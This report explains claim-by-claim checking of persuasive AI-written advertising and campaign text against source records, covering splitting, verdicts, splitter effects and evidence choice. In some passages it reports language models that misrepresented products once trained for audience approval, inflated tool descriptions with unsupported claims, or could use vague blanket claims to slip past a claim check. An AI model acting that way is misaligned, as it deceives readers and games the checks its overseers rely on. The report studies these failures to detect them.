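# Checking persuasive AI-generated text claim by claim against its source material

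## What claim-by-claim checking is and why persuasive text needs it

Claim-by-claim checking tests a text against its source material. This report covers its use on persuasive text written by language models. Someone gives a model source material, such as a product's specification sheet, a candidate's biography or a charity's briefing, and asks for an advertisement, a campaign statement or a fundraising appeal. A checker (a person, a second model, or both) then breaks the text into separate statements and checks whether the source material supports each one.

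At least one company already does this across whole product catalogues. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that turns a product's listing, specifications and photos into a 15-second video advertisement. Generative models invent plausible details. In one of the paper's examples, a script calls a suitcase "unbreakable" when the listing does not. To catch such errors, a language model checks every claim in each script against the listing, stored facts about the product and any text visible in the listing photos. It quotes the unsupported words, and those lines go back for rewriting.

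An invented pair of headphones will serve as the standing example. The product record reads:

> Battery 30 hours with noise cancelling off, 20 hours with it on. Water resistance IPX4 (splashes only). Ear-cup shell 35% recycled plastic.

The advertisement that a model generated from it, also invented, reads:

> 30 hours of battery. Active noise cancelling. Made with recycled plastic. Ready for any weather. The sound you deserve.

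Most people who see the two side by side will feel that something is wrong with the advertisement, probably more than one thing. Claim-by-claim checking catches some of these problems.

### From text to verdict

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) calls the general method "decompose-then-verify". The first step is selection, in which the checker keeps only the sentences that state something checkable. The checker drops "The sound you deserve", for example, because no measurement could show it to be true or false. Such praise is called puffery.

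The checker then splits what remains into atomic claims, short statements that each make one assertion. This step is called decomposition. The checker also rewrites claims so that they keep their meaning when they stand alone, which is called decontextualization. For example, "30 hours of battery" becomes "The battery of these headphones lasts 30 hours".

The next step is to find evidence. A general fact-checker has to search the web or an encyclopedia, but the evidence for an advertisement is usually at hand. For the headphones, it is three short entries.

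A verifier is the model or procedure that compares a claim with the evidence and returns a verdict. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a retrieval module returns a set of snippets $E_i$ for each claim $c_i$, and the verifier assigns a label $y_i$ based on $c_i$ and $E_i$. The verifier does not consider the other claims in the text.

Adding up the labels gives a score for the whole text. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often chatbots make things up over a conversation, divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of extracted claims that can be verified. Factual precision is instead the share of claims that the source supports.

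The last step is correction. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) presents a report-writing system that rewords an unsupported claim if it is merely imprecise and otherwise deletes it. In the video advertisements, "a full year of battery life" became "up to 12 months", the wording in the listing.

For the headphones the procedure gives this:

| Sentence | Verdict | Ground in the record |
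|---|---|---|
| 30 hours of battery | supported | 30 hours with noise cancelling off |
| Active noise cancelling | supported | a separate battery figure for noise cancelling on |
| Made with recycled plastic | supported | ear-cup shell, 35% |
| Ready for any weather | contradicted | splashes only |
| The sound you deserve | none | no checkable claim |

Three of the four checkable claims have support, so factual precision is 75%. Even these easy cases require a little inference. The word "active" doesn't appear in the record, so the verifier has to infer that the noise cancelling is active because it can be switched off and uses battery power.

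### The three verdicts

A claim is "supported" if the source backs it, "contradicted" if the source conflicts with it, and "not found" if the source does not settle it either way. The headphone advertisement has no "not found" claims, but "Folds flat" would be one because the record has no entry on folding.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give a stricter version for claims with several parts. A claim is supported only if the evidence backs every part, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with any part. They call all other claims inconclusive, including those for which pieces of evidence conflict with each other. They had three people apply these labels to 320 claims from model-written text, using web search results as the evidence. The annotators found 55% of the claims supported, 42% inconclusive and just under 3% contradicted. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song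 and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label. Many other systems also use two labels.

Merging the two is reasonable for general text, but a seller loses useful information. The seller has to remove "Ready for any weather" but may only need to check "Folds flat" with the person who designed the hinge. Merging them also invites the mistake of treating a lack of support as evidence that a claim is false. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that users of some automated scores routinely do this.

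Sales text may need more labels, because embellishment is common in advertising. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), which tests shopping assistants against a shop's catalogue, sorts claims about a product's attributes into supported, embellished, contradicted and ungrounded. Under the three verdicts used here, an embellished claim counts as contradicted if the record rules out the stronger statement, and as not found if the record does not fully support it.

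### Supported, true and misleading

According to *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, expects product claims to be truthful, not misleading, and supported by evidence. These are three separate requirements, but people who talk about "checking the facts" of an advertisement often treat them as one.

A claim is supported if it agrees with the source document, whether or not it is true of the world. If the laboratory made an error and the headphones really run for 24 hours with noise cancelling off, "30 hours of battery" is false but still supported, because the record contains the same error. Likewise, "folds flat" gets the verdict "not found" if nobody entered that fact in the record, even if the headphones do fold flat. Motetti and colleagues note that research on the "factuality" of model-written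 text has used the word for both support and truth, with some work measuring agreement with the cited sources and some measuring agreement with an external answer.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of 18 AI agent set-ups on 230 financial questions, shows that a claim can have support in its source without being true, and can be true without that support. Its audit first checks whether the agent's own log of retrieved text, tool outputs and calculations backs a claim, and then whether outside evidence confirms or refutes it. A claim that repeats a faulty tool output passes the first check because the error is in the log. Between 43% and 91% of the claims without backing in the log turned out to be true. The questions were open ones about finance, so the agents could draw on what the models had learned in training. If a model had never encountered the product it was describing, fewer of its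 unbacked claims would probably be true.

The verdict also depends on how much of the source the checker receives. When Agarwaal and colleagues left out the text on the listing photos, their checker flagged numbers as unsupported even though they were printed on the packaging. Human raters judged its verdicts correct in 94% of cases with the photo text and in 50% without it.

Checkers ask whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true, mostly because they can determine support from their desks. Someone who reviews a thousand advertisements a day can't test the battery life of a thousand products. If a supported claim proves false, someone can also find the entry in the product record behind it and the person who made that entry. But a product record is at best a substitute for the evidence that a regulator has in mind, and a perfect score against a bad record is little evidence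 that the claims are true.

Text can also mislead when nothing in it is false. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, define misleading content as factually correct content with an implied meaning that is false or unsupported. Their example is a sentence in which John has a fight with Marilyn and decides to end the relationship. Readers assume that the fight came first, and usually that it was part of the reason. If John had decided the week before, the sentence would be true but would still leave readers with a false belief.

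The headphone advertisement works in the same way. The record supports both "30 hours of battery" and "Active noise cancelling". Together, they suggest 30 hours with noise cancelling on, but the record gives 20. The 30-hour suggestion is an implied claim, which is something readers take a text to say although no sentence states it. "Made with recycled plastic" is a milder example, since readers may well picture more recycled plastic than the actual 35% of one part.

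Decomposition makes this harder to see. The false impression about the battery comes from two adjacent sentences, and the method starts by separating them and sending each to the verifier alone. Kekatos and colleagues point out that, in general, a way of splitting claims can preserve their truth but lose what they imply. US advertising law, by contrast, considers the net impression, the overall message that an advertisement leaves with its audience. Some checkers try to address this problem. The verifier instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) include a verdict for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. That helps when the omission is within one claim, as with the recycled plastic, but it is less clear that it helps when the impression comes from two claims together.

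### What sets persuasive text apart

Most of the methods were developed on other kinds of text. Song and colleagues observe that the early metrics suit "fact-dense and formulaic text (e.g., biographies)", in which nearly every sentence lists names, dates and places. They counted about two verifiable claims per sentence in model-written biographies, compared with 0.92 in everyday chatbot answers and 0.03 in short stories. Persuasive text mixes these kinds of writing, often within a sentence, and has a different purpose from a biography or a summary.

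Copywriters may see leaving inconvenient facts out of an advertisement as part of their job, whereas omitting an important fact makes a summary bad. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of model-written property listings, describes copywriting as communicating product information, "often selectively", to shape what buyers think. Its account, which is useful to a checker, separates a house's raw attributes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as floor area or distance to the station, from the features mentioned in the listing, such as "bright room" or "prime location". The attributes are matters of record, and each feature has a strength $s_j$ between 0 and 1 that depends on them. "Bright room" suggests a high floor, a southern exposure and modern lighting without committing the seller to any of them. The study's system may mention a feature once its estimated strength reaches one half.

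A verifier can compare an attribute with a record directly. With a feature such as "spacious", it has to decide how much floor area qualifies, and people disagree about that. When Wu and colleagues checked 636 of these labels, the model matched human annotators about 60% of the time, roughly as often as the humans matched each other. Most of the disagreements concerned subjective features such as style. Their stated aim is "grounded persuasion", meaning persuasive content that stays faithful in its factual details. That aim is reasonable, but it still lets the seller choose which details to include.

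A single absolute word can turn a supported claim into a contradicted one. The record would have supported "Ready for a light shower", but the word "any" makes the claim contradict it. A superlative such as "the longest battery life in its class" can't be checked against the record for one product, because that record contains nothing about the product's rivals. The verdict has to be "not found", however good the battery is.

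A claim-by-claim check can miss vague praise. *Toolflation* (2026) studies AI agents that write descriptions of the software tools they are selling, and its checker counts a data field as claimed only if the description names it. A seller could therefore promote its tool with phrases like "full details" or "complete data" without raising the measure of unsupported claims. To address this, the researchers had a second model look for such blanket claims. One of the five seller models was already inflating its descriptions with specific unsupported claims, and the extra count revealed no hidden inflation by the other four. Sellers in that market largely did not use vague claims to avoid the check, but a writer under pressure to both sell and score well on a claim check would have good reason to do so.

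Perhaps the most important difference from an encyclopedia entry is that persuasive text is rewarded for changing the reader's mind. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write pitches, campaign statements and posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, then trained them on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. Measures of misbehaviour, including misrepresentation of the product, rose in nine of ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they checked 466,769 claims by models arguing about politics and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

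Audiences do not screen for inaccurate claims themselves. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

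## Selecting checkable sentences and splitting them into claims

Before a verifier can check a text against its source material, someone has to decide which sentences make checkable claims and how to divide them into separate claims. Different decisions can give the same text very different scores.

### FActScore and the atomic fact

The usual method comes from *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial AI systems to write a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

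FActScore splits text into individual facts because whole sentences are too coarse to grade. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Marking such a sentence wrong ignores the facts it gets right, and annotators often disagree about what counts as "partly supported".

Suppose a text $y$ splits into $n$ atomic facts. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the knowledge source supports fact number $i$, and 0 if it does not. The factual precision of the text is then

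$$f(y) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. In results published in 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, with about 26 facts per biography, and ChatGPT scored 58.3%, with about 35. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%, with about 41. These scores are now out of date, but the formula is still used.

The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet these conditions reasonably well, but advertisements often don't. People can argue about whether a record supports "spacious", and the formula gives an error in the battery life the same weight as one in the colour of the carrying case, although most buyers care more about the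 battery life.

FActScore also has no step for excluding praise. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the PerplexityAI facts marked unsupported to find out why a system with web search did not score higher. Five were subjective. In one, the system had repeated as fact a journalist's tribute that called the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements heroic.

### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which provides more current evidence, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for made-up content. After splitting a text into claims, SAFE rewrites vague references, so that "his film credits" becomes "Lanny Flaherty's film credits", and then discards claims it classifies as irrelevant.

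SAFE also introduced a score for completeness, because a text that makes one safe claim has perfect factual precision. If a text has $S$ supported claims, its recall is $R_K = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full marks. The final score combines recall with factual precision, $P$:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

This makes sense for an answer to a question, which can be too short, but less sense for an advertisement. Although an advertisement can leave out something important, counting its claims won't show what is missing.

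Song and colleagues, who built VeriScore, found that SAFE split text too finely and extracted claims it should have left out, such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". From one passage on Longwood House, it extracted separate claims that the house was a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. An error in that passage could therefore count several times.

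VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place. The model reads up to three sentences before the current sentence and one after it, so it can replace pronouns. In 360 comparisons, human annotators preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. However, their instructions were to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The result is good evidence that VeriScore keeps out opinions and trivia, but weaker evidence that its claims are better in other ways.

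Researchers now use VeriScore for much of what FActScore used to do. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which trains models to make fewer false statements in long answers, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares its own method with SAFE, VeriScore and three newer systems, one of which saves time by running searches only for claims that the model is unsure about. FActScore now has an open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), and researchers still use FActScore's biographies as test data.

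### Claimify, stage by stage

VeriScore selects, rewrites and splits sentences in a single prompt. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify does this in separate stages, which makes it easier to see which stage introduced an error.

Ordinary software first divides the text into sentences. The selection stage uses the five sentences on either side of each sentence as context, and the later stages use only the five before it.

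In the selection step, a language model reads each sentence and decides whether to drop it, pass it on whole or cut out any part that can't be checked. In a test sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second", the model removed "mind blowing" and kept the rest. The model makes this decision three times, and the sentence goes forward if the model finds something checkable in at least two of the three attempts.

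The next stage, disambiguation, deals with sentences that have more than one reading. The ambiguity can be in a reference, as in "They will update the policy next year", or in the grammar. For example, one test sentence cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best answers to the climate crisis, then added that solar could dominate the US grid within ten years. Readers can't tell whether CNN or the writer made that prediction. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

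Dropping ambiguous sentences is reasonable when measuring a model's accuracy on clear claims, but it is a bad policy for checking persuasive text. Reviewers should see a campaign statement that makes the candidate's own prediction seem backed by a newspaper. A checker for campaign text should therefore send ambiguous sentences to a person.

In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits each remaining sentence into claims that make sense on their own. It puts words inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reviewer can then see which words the model added.

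Done by hand on the headphone advertisement, these stages give the following:

| Sentence | Selection | Standalone claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours of battery | keep | The battery of [these headphones] lasts 30 hours |
| Active noise cancelling | keep | [These headphones] have active noise cancelling |
| Made with recycled plastic | keep | [These headphones] contain recycled plastic |
| Ready for any weather | keep, with some hesitation | [These headphones] can withstand any weather |
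| The sound you deserve | drop | none |

The wording of a claim can determine its verdict. "Made with recycled plastic" could mean that the headphones contain some recycled plastic or that they are made of it. The table uses "contain", which the record supports. If the splitter had written "are made of", the verifier would have had good reason to reject the claim, since only part of the ear-cup shell is recycled plastic.

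### Where selection draws the line

Selection removes most puffery. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that a sentence is checkable if it is specific enough for a fact-checker to know how to find relevant evidence. This test excludes "The sound you deserve," because no fact-checker would know where to look for evidence of what sound a customer deserves.

"Ready for any weather" is harder to classify. A fact-checker could compare it with the record's entry for water resistance, but a model instructed to ignore generic statements and opinions might well drop it because it sounds like a slogan.

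The score depends heavily on whether the checker keeps these two sentences. If it keeps both, three of five claims have support, and factual precision is 60%. If it drops only "The sound you deserve", the score is 75%. If it drops both, the score is 100%, and the advertisement's one contradicted claim is not counted.

For sales text, then, it seems better to keep too many sentences than too few. A useful rule is to keep a sentence if some entry in a product record, even one nobody has filled in yet, could confirm or refute it. A reviewer needs only a few seconds to dismiss a slogan kept by mistake, but no later stage will catch a false claim discarded during selection.

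People also need practice to make this distinction consistently. Three annotators labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.54 in a second practice round, and it reached 0.72 on the main set. Where both annotators of a sentence felt confident, it was 0.86. Advertising copy would probably be harder to label than Copilot's answers, because so much of it mixes description with praise.

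### Three tests of the extracted claims

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other systems on the same answers. They checked whether the extracted claims follow from the text (entailment), cover everything checkable in it (coverage), and each include enough context (decontextualization).

The source text entailed 99.0% of Claimify's claims, roughly the same as VeriScore's 99.2%, compared with 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for DnD. A language model made these judgements, and when the researchers labelled 80 of the claims themselves, they disagreed with it on five. A common fault was adding outside knowledge. One extracted claim mentioned "NASA's Curiosity rover", although the text never linked the rover to NASA. The addition is true, but the verifier is then checking something the writer did not say. A splitter could likewise add outside facts about a famous brand to claims extracted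 from an advertisement.

A system can score high on entailment by extracting very little, so coverage matters just as much. Annotators found a factual claim in about one in ten of the sentences that Claimify had rejected as having none. The researchers also broke sentences into smaller elements and counted how many of the verifiable ones appeared in the extracted claims. Claimify captured 87.6% of them and VeriScore only 56.1%, though VeriScore's claims included almost nothing unverifiable.

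These figures may not apply to advertisements, because the researchers excluded sentences they considered invalid, including fragments such as "Monitoring the conservation status of species that are at risk of extinction". All five lines of the headphone advertisement are fragments too.

The third test is the most original because it checks whether a claim that looks complete could still mislead a fact-checker. Earlier studies asked people whether a claim looked complete. Suppose the text reports that Jane Doe, on a podcast about electric vehicles, clashed with John Smith over his support for government regulations. A splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then finds that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare, and the verifier rejects the claim, even though the healthcare evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence about the podcast.

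The test therefore measures whether the missing context would change the verdict:

1. A language model takes the claim $C$ and writes a second version, $C_{\max}$, with as much context as the text allows. Here it would add the podcast and its subject.
2. A search engine finds evidence for $C$ and for $C_{\max}$ separately.
3. A verifier judges each version against its own evidence. If $C$ has support, the verifier also checks whether the evidence for $C$ supports $C_{\max}$.

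If $C$ and $C_{\max}$ get different verdicts, $C$ usually needed the extra context. The one exception is when the evidence found for $C$ also supports $C_{\max}$, which means the shorter claim led to a better search.

The extra check in step 3 catches claims that get the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, one sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter reduces this to "Miller has been described as an architect", the search could find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the verifier would mark the claim as supported.

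About 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed with Google Search and 80.5% with Bing. The other systems scored between 78% and 79%, so Claimify's advantage is small. With Google, roughly one claim in nine received a different verdict because it lacked context, and a further 8% received the correct verdict but from the wrong evidence.

Confusing one Miller with another is unlikely when the only evidence is the record of a single product. But the test, like decontextualization in general, can only restore context that is somewhere in the text. The headphone advertisement leaves out the condition that the 30 hours apply with noise cancelling off, so rewriting "30 hours of battery" using only the advertisement can't restore it.

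### Claims in political posts

Political writing is a harder test of extraction because much of it is opinion, sarcasm and accusation. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to extract the main claims from each of a set of 30-tweet batches about the 2020 US presidential election. One of the researchers had manually identified 338 claims in twelve of these batches. The model recovered 190 of them, or 56%. It matched 29% exactly and 27% in part, for instance with a claim that was broader or had a different emphasis. On tweets about the 2022 football World Cup, it recovered 63%.

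The model was much better at avoiding claims that the tweets didn't make. The researcher compared its election claims with their source tweets and found that 88% of the pairings were correct. Most of the errors were extrapolations. For example, the model extracted "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that blamed FIFA for "enabling situations like this". It also took some sarcastic tweets literally.

Chausson and Ross wanted claims that take a side, such as "Trump is great", and told the model to strip away the events and evidence behind them, so the 56% doesn't measure how often a splitter misses a fact. A fact-checker would do nearly the opposite. Summarizing 30 tweets is also a different task from splitting one sentence. Still, anyone who checks campaign statements has to separate accusations from the facts offered to support them, and the study suggests that a single pass by a capable model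 will leave out many claims that a careful reader would list.

### Why "atomic" has no end point

An atomic claim is supposed to make one assertion, but it is hard to say what counts as one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim about California and one about New York. One could also extract the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and even that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their tests because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting.

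Other researchers have tried to define it. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measure it as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

A claim with one piece of information has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. The scale goes down to −1 for claims that are partly trivial, such as "String exists", where String is a book. The scale is convenient, but it assumes that people can already count pieces of information, which was the original difficulty.

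*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a system for checking and repairing splits, uses grammar instead. A claim fails its test if it joins two clauses that each have a subject and a verb, contains an adverbial clause (one that begins with a word like "when" or "because"), or contains a relative clause with its own subject. A program can apply this rule the same way every time. In a sample of 200 claims, the rule wrongly flagged 4%, compared with 19% for a simple search for words like "and" and "because". But it deliberately allows joined nouns, so the sentence about California and New York counts as atomic, although Metropolitansky and Larson would split it.

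### How the choice of splitter changes the score

There is no agreed point at which to stop splitting a sentence, so the same text can score differently depending on the splitter. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* by Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a splitter extracts only the claim that he was a mathematician, the sentence scores 100%. If it extracts four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation, the score is 50%. If it extracts "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", the score is 0%, because each claim contains an error.

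Wanner and colleagues found the same effect, though less extreme, in real data. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models and changed only the splitter. The FActScores changed, so part of a model's apparent accuracy came from the splitter.

They proposed to rate splitters by the average number of extracted claims per biography that the original sentences support. The results ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. The highest figure belonged to their own method, which draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements rest on simple facts about the properties and relations of things. This measure rewards thoroughness, but Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that a splitter could also do well on it by repeating the same claim in different words. (Trivial claims can inflate a text's factual precision in much the same way.)

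Huang therefore scores a split on three things: whether the claims together cover the original, whether each one is faithful to it, and whether they avoid overlapping. A splitter that returns the sentence unchanged does well on the first two and gets zero on the third. The faithfulness check matters because language models sometimes correct mistakes without being asked. If a biography gives the wrong birth date and the splitter writes down the right one, the verifier finds support for it, and the biography gets credit for a fact it got wrong. The same could happen if a splitter has access to the product record while splitting the advertisement, so it is safer to show it only the advertisement.

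### When splitting helps and when it hurts

The claim size that yields the most correct verdicts depends on the verifier. Lu and colleagues gave several small verifiers claims of different sizes and measured each one's confidence in its verdicts. Confidence was highest for one verifier when each claim contained a single piece of information, and for another when each contained four.

They then trained a system to keep splitting a claim for as long as this raised the verifier's confidence. Confidence rose by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. On ChatGPT's more complicated claims, the system sometimes lowered accuracy. For claims with four pieces of information, a verifier with access to Wikipedia passages had slightly higher confidence than with FActScore's splitter (0.644 against 0.616) but much lower accuracy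 (0.652 against 0.844).

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares this system with others, including the paper's own small model, which was trained simultaneously to help the verifier reach correct verdicts and to write claims that a second model rated highly for quality. The accuracy measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to supported and unsupported text.

| Splitter | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
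|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.51% |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.76% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.66 | 65.91% |
| *Distill and Align* | 8.14 | 71.75% |

Splitting sentences too much and splitting them too little both worked poorly. FActScore's splitter produced many overlapping and obvious claims, and human raters gave it almost no credit for avoiding repetition. The system from Lu and colleagues hardly split sentences at all, and in one set of long chatbot answers it caught only 8% of the answers with unsupported content. When several claims stay together, a search tends to find evidence for the true ones and miss the evidence against the false one.

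The two best splitters differ by only two percentage points, so a moderate number of claims seems to matter more than special training. Training on the verifier's verdicts alone led the small model to split less and lowered its score on a set of general-knowledge answers below that of the same model without any training.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a claim clearly helped verification only when each part came with evidence chosen for that part.

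Most of this matters less for a short advertisement with a short record, because the verifier can read the whole record every time. The bigger risk is that the splitter separates words that have to stay together.

### Conditions, comparisons and "up to"

Suppose the headphone advertisement had made a plainly false claim: "30 hours of battery with noise cancelling on". The record gives 20 hours. A splitter that wants the smallest possible claims could turn this into "The battery lasts 30 hours" and "The headphones have noise cancelling". The record supports both, and the false sentence scores 100%. Nothing in either claim is wrong. The error was in the link between them, and the splitter removed it. (When two separate sentences imply such a link without stating it, even a perfect splitter loses it.)

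Cutting words can also make an accurate sentence look false. The listing from the video advertisements, for example, gave the battery life as "up to 12 months". If a script repeats these words and the splitter drops "up to", the claim becomes "The battery lasts 12 months". The listing doesn't support that claim, so a strict verifier will flag the script even though its wording matches the source exactly.

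Splitting can damage comparisons in a similar way. A checker can verify "twice the battery life of our previous model" only with records of both products. If the splitter drops "of our previous model", the claim no longer has a definite meaning, and a later stage may discard it as puffery.

Some recent splitters try to prevent this. The one in *Distill and Align* lists the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and negation, before splitting it. *CREDENCE* checks that every name, date and number in the original appears somewhere in the claims, and repairs the split if one is missing. This check would catch the loss of "30" but not of "with noise cancelling off", which is neither a name nor a number. Its atomicity rule could even do harm, because "The battery lasts 30 hours when noise cancelling is off" contains an adverbial clause, so the system would treat it as two claims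 and cut it at "when". It also can't rely on a language model to repair a bad split. Tran and colleagues show that such repairs sometimes introduce new faults, and they allow only one attempt.

Keeping claims small conflicts with keeping them complete. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the same conflict and handles it at the evidence stage, by rescoring each piece of evidence against the full claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) changes the form of the claim instead. In its example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the population is stored as a core claim, with the year and the exclusion attached as separate qualifiers. The verifier receives all three parts together and marks any that are wrong. The parts each count as one unit in the score, so a wrong year lowers the score by one unit out of three, whereas VeriScore would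 reject the whole claim.

On 157 biographies, this brought the scores slightly closer to human annotators' scores. With the largest Qwen model tested, the average error was 0.082, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. More usefully, a reviewer can see which part failed.

The partial score is harder to defend for an advertisement. "30 hours of battery with noise cancelling on" would get one unit out of two, since the battery lasts 30 hours under some conditions. But someone who buys the headphones for long flights gets 20 hours with noise cancelling on, so the sentence is false for them. When deciding whether to publish, a checker should treat a figure and its condition as one claim.

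## Comparing each claim with the source

A verifier needs a list of standalone claims and source material to check them against. Someone must choose what counts as evidence before any model runs, and that choice often determines the verdict.

### Tables, listings, biographies and studies

The easiest source to check against is an attribute table, which lists one property and its value per row. A program can check a claim about battery life directly against the battery row. But the table covers only the properties someone entered.

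Listings are harder because they mix facts with praise. In the suitcase advertisement from Agarwaal and colleagues, the script used the word "unbreakable", while the product record listed the shell as scratch-resistant and tough. A laboratory can test scratch resistance, but "tough" is too vague to support a stronger word. Packaging often has exact figures missing from the listing, such as weight or capacity, but a program first has to read them from a photo.

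Campaign and fundraising text is based on longer documents, such as candidate biographies and policy platforms. A biography can support "served on the school board from 2014 to 2018", but it rarely settles "turned the schools around", because that claim credits the candidate with a result. Finding the same boast in the biography isn't evidence that it's true. A policy platform shows what a candidate has promised, so it supports "plans to cut bus fares" but can't settle whether cheaper fares would bring passengers back.

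Cited studies take the most work to check because the briefing usually contains only a summary of the study. Suppose a charity's briefing says that free school meals raise attendance by 20%, but the study found this only among girls in one district. An appeal that repeats the briefing's claim would misstate the study even though it matches the briefing. The checker should therefore compare any claim that begins "research shows" with the study itself.

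### Units, dates and versions

A number means little without its unit. One smartphone script that Agarwaal and colleagues reviewed included the line "Power through with a 5000 battery", which omits "mAh" (milliampere-hours, a measure of electric charge). In their system, this counts as awkward phrasing. It is also a problem for verification, because a reader could take 5000 to mean charging cycles or even hours, neither of which matches the record.

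Dates matter most for claims about people. A 2022 biography may say that a candidate chairs the housing committee, but the candidate may have left since then. The checker should keep each source's date next to the evidence and be suspicious of present-tense claims when the source is old. Which dates are acceptable depends on the purpose. Akhter and colleagues studied rumours during news events, so they allowed only evidence that existed when the rumour appeared. For an advertisement, the checker needs a record that will be correct on the day the advertisement runs.

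Product versions cause a similar problem, because this year's headphones may have the same name as last year's but a different battery. Matching products by identifier is safer than matching them by name. *Toolflation*, for instance, tests whether a data tool has found the right product by comparing Amazon's product code before looking at the price or rating the tool returned.

### Conflicting sources and sources that are advertising

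When two sources disagree, the verifier needs a rule about which one to follow. *AdProducer* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, includes such a rule in the instructions for its automated judge. The judge receives a reference video, official product images and a set of verified facts, and must follow the images and facts where the video conflicts with them. A headphone maker could rank the laboratory's test report first, then the specification sheet, then the listing. It should write down this order before the checking starts, because a verifier that finds two battery figures may otherwise pick the one that matches the advertisement.

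A ranking also helps when the source is itself marketing. If last year's copywriter exaggerated in the listing and the verifier accepts it as evidence, this year's advertisement can repeat the exaggeration and still count as supported. *Toolflation* avoids this problem. It gave each seller in its market the vendor's original description of the tool and one real record of the tool's output, but counted only the output record as evidence. A vendor's earlier claim to supply product ratings therefore did not support a new claim to supply them. A shop could similarly require the specification sheet to support every factual claim and use the listing only for names and tone.

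### Finding the right passage

The verifier can read all of a three-line product record, but a 40-page policy platform or a folder of studies usually requires a search step, called retrieval.

The common method turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program does the same for the claim and returns the closest passages. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this method to search summaries of 24,451 articles by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The summary of the article about a given political claim was among the three closest results 96% of the time and among the six closest 98%.

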